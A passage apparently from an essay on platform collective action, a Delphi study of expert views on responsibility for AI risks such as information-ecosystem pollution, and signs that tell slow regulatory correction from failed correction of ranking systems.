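Group members also need to know that others agree with them. Suppose 58 of 100 students want a platform gone, the same share as Bursztyn's participants who would have preferred a world without Instagram, and each of the 58 would quit if they expected at least 50 people to join them. If they knew one another's views, they could leave together. But if each believed that only 30 agreed, all of them would stay, and their continued use would make the platform look popular. The threshold is invented, but the problem is realistic,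 because users no longer see people who have left a platform complaining on it.

The same intermediaries can help people organise. Jedlička notes that the printing press spread the ideas of the Reformation, and a ranker that promotes outrage can help a protest movement find members. This works best for grievances that make people angry quickly. A gradual loss of accuracy in official summaries is harder to organise around, because no one is obviously to blame and posts about it are dull. Opposing movements may also see different evidence and blame different people, so many people could resist without agreeing on what to fix. Researchers could test this by asking users of different feeds what they think has gone wrong and whether they believe their neighbours agree.

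### Whom experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks from AI and said who should address them. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. This one had three rounds, from September to November 2025.

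One of the risks was pollution of the information ecosystem, which the study defines as personalised, AI-generated misinformation that leaves people without a shared view of reality. About 22% of the experts named it among their three greatest concerns. Across nearly all the risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, typically scoring both groups 4 or 5 out of 5. They typically gave members of the public affected by AI only 2 or 3 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability.

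Some experts disagreed about the information ecosystem in particular. One put the main responsibility on the companies that deploy AI, because they choose the ranking, the default settings and the audience, and profit from the engagement. Another thought the panel overestimated how much a developer of general-purpose models could do, though some firms both develop and deploy models. For the British consultation tool, OpenAI developed the model and the government department deployed it.

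Saeri and colleagues used one rating to cover whether someone ought to act, whether they can, and whether they help cause the harm. A high score therefore doesn't show who is in control.

The groups with the most responsibility may have little reason to act. A developer that slows down to make its product safer can lose customers, while the benefits go mainly to other people. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, told MIT Sloan that laws, treaties and other forms of collective action may therefore be necessary. Saeri and colleagues also warn that when many parties share responsibility, each may leave the work to the others. These are the opinions of people who study AI risk, some of whom volunteered for the panel, so they may be more worried than other experts. The panel rated who should act but did not rate which remedies would work.

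### Telling slow correction from failed correction

A regulator that takes two years to act may just be slow, or it may never catch up. The table lists signs that could help tell which is the case.

| What to observe | Correction is slow | Correction is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first evidence to a changed system | Gets shorter with each case | Grows until every finding concerns a system that the company has already replaced |
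| The outcome after the change | Moves back toward its earlier level | Stays where it was |
| Independent measurement | Outsiders can repeat the company's tests | Outsiders have to trust the company's figures |
| Doing without the intermediary | Staff can still read a sample of the originals | Nobody has the skills, or the originals are gone |
| Agreement about the facts | People with different feeds accept the same measurements | Each side accepts only its own |
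| The price of leaving alone | Falls | Rises, even as more people want everyone to leave |

The signs may conflict. In Europe, researchers have gained a legal right to more data, which suggests slow correction, but the largest platforms have resisted giving them even public data. In the X experiment, opinions didn't move back when people switched the ranker off, but seven weeks is too short to show that the change is permanent. The four-week prices from Bursztyn's students come from a single experiment, so nobody can yet say whether leaving is becoming harder.

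A regulator that orders a new ranking could announce beforehand what it expects to change, by how much and by when. Without a deadline, anyone could describe a failure as a delay. The regulator might, for example, expect the share of hostile political posts in people's feeds to fall by a third within six months, and hostility between parties' supporters to fall within two years. The company could introduce the new ranking in randomly chosen regions first, so that researchers could separate its effects from those of an election or a war. If hostile posts became rarer but the parties' supporters stayed as hostile to each other, the regulator would know that changing the ranking wasn't enough.
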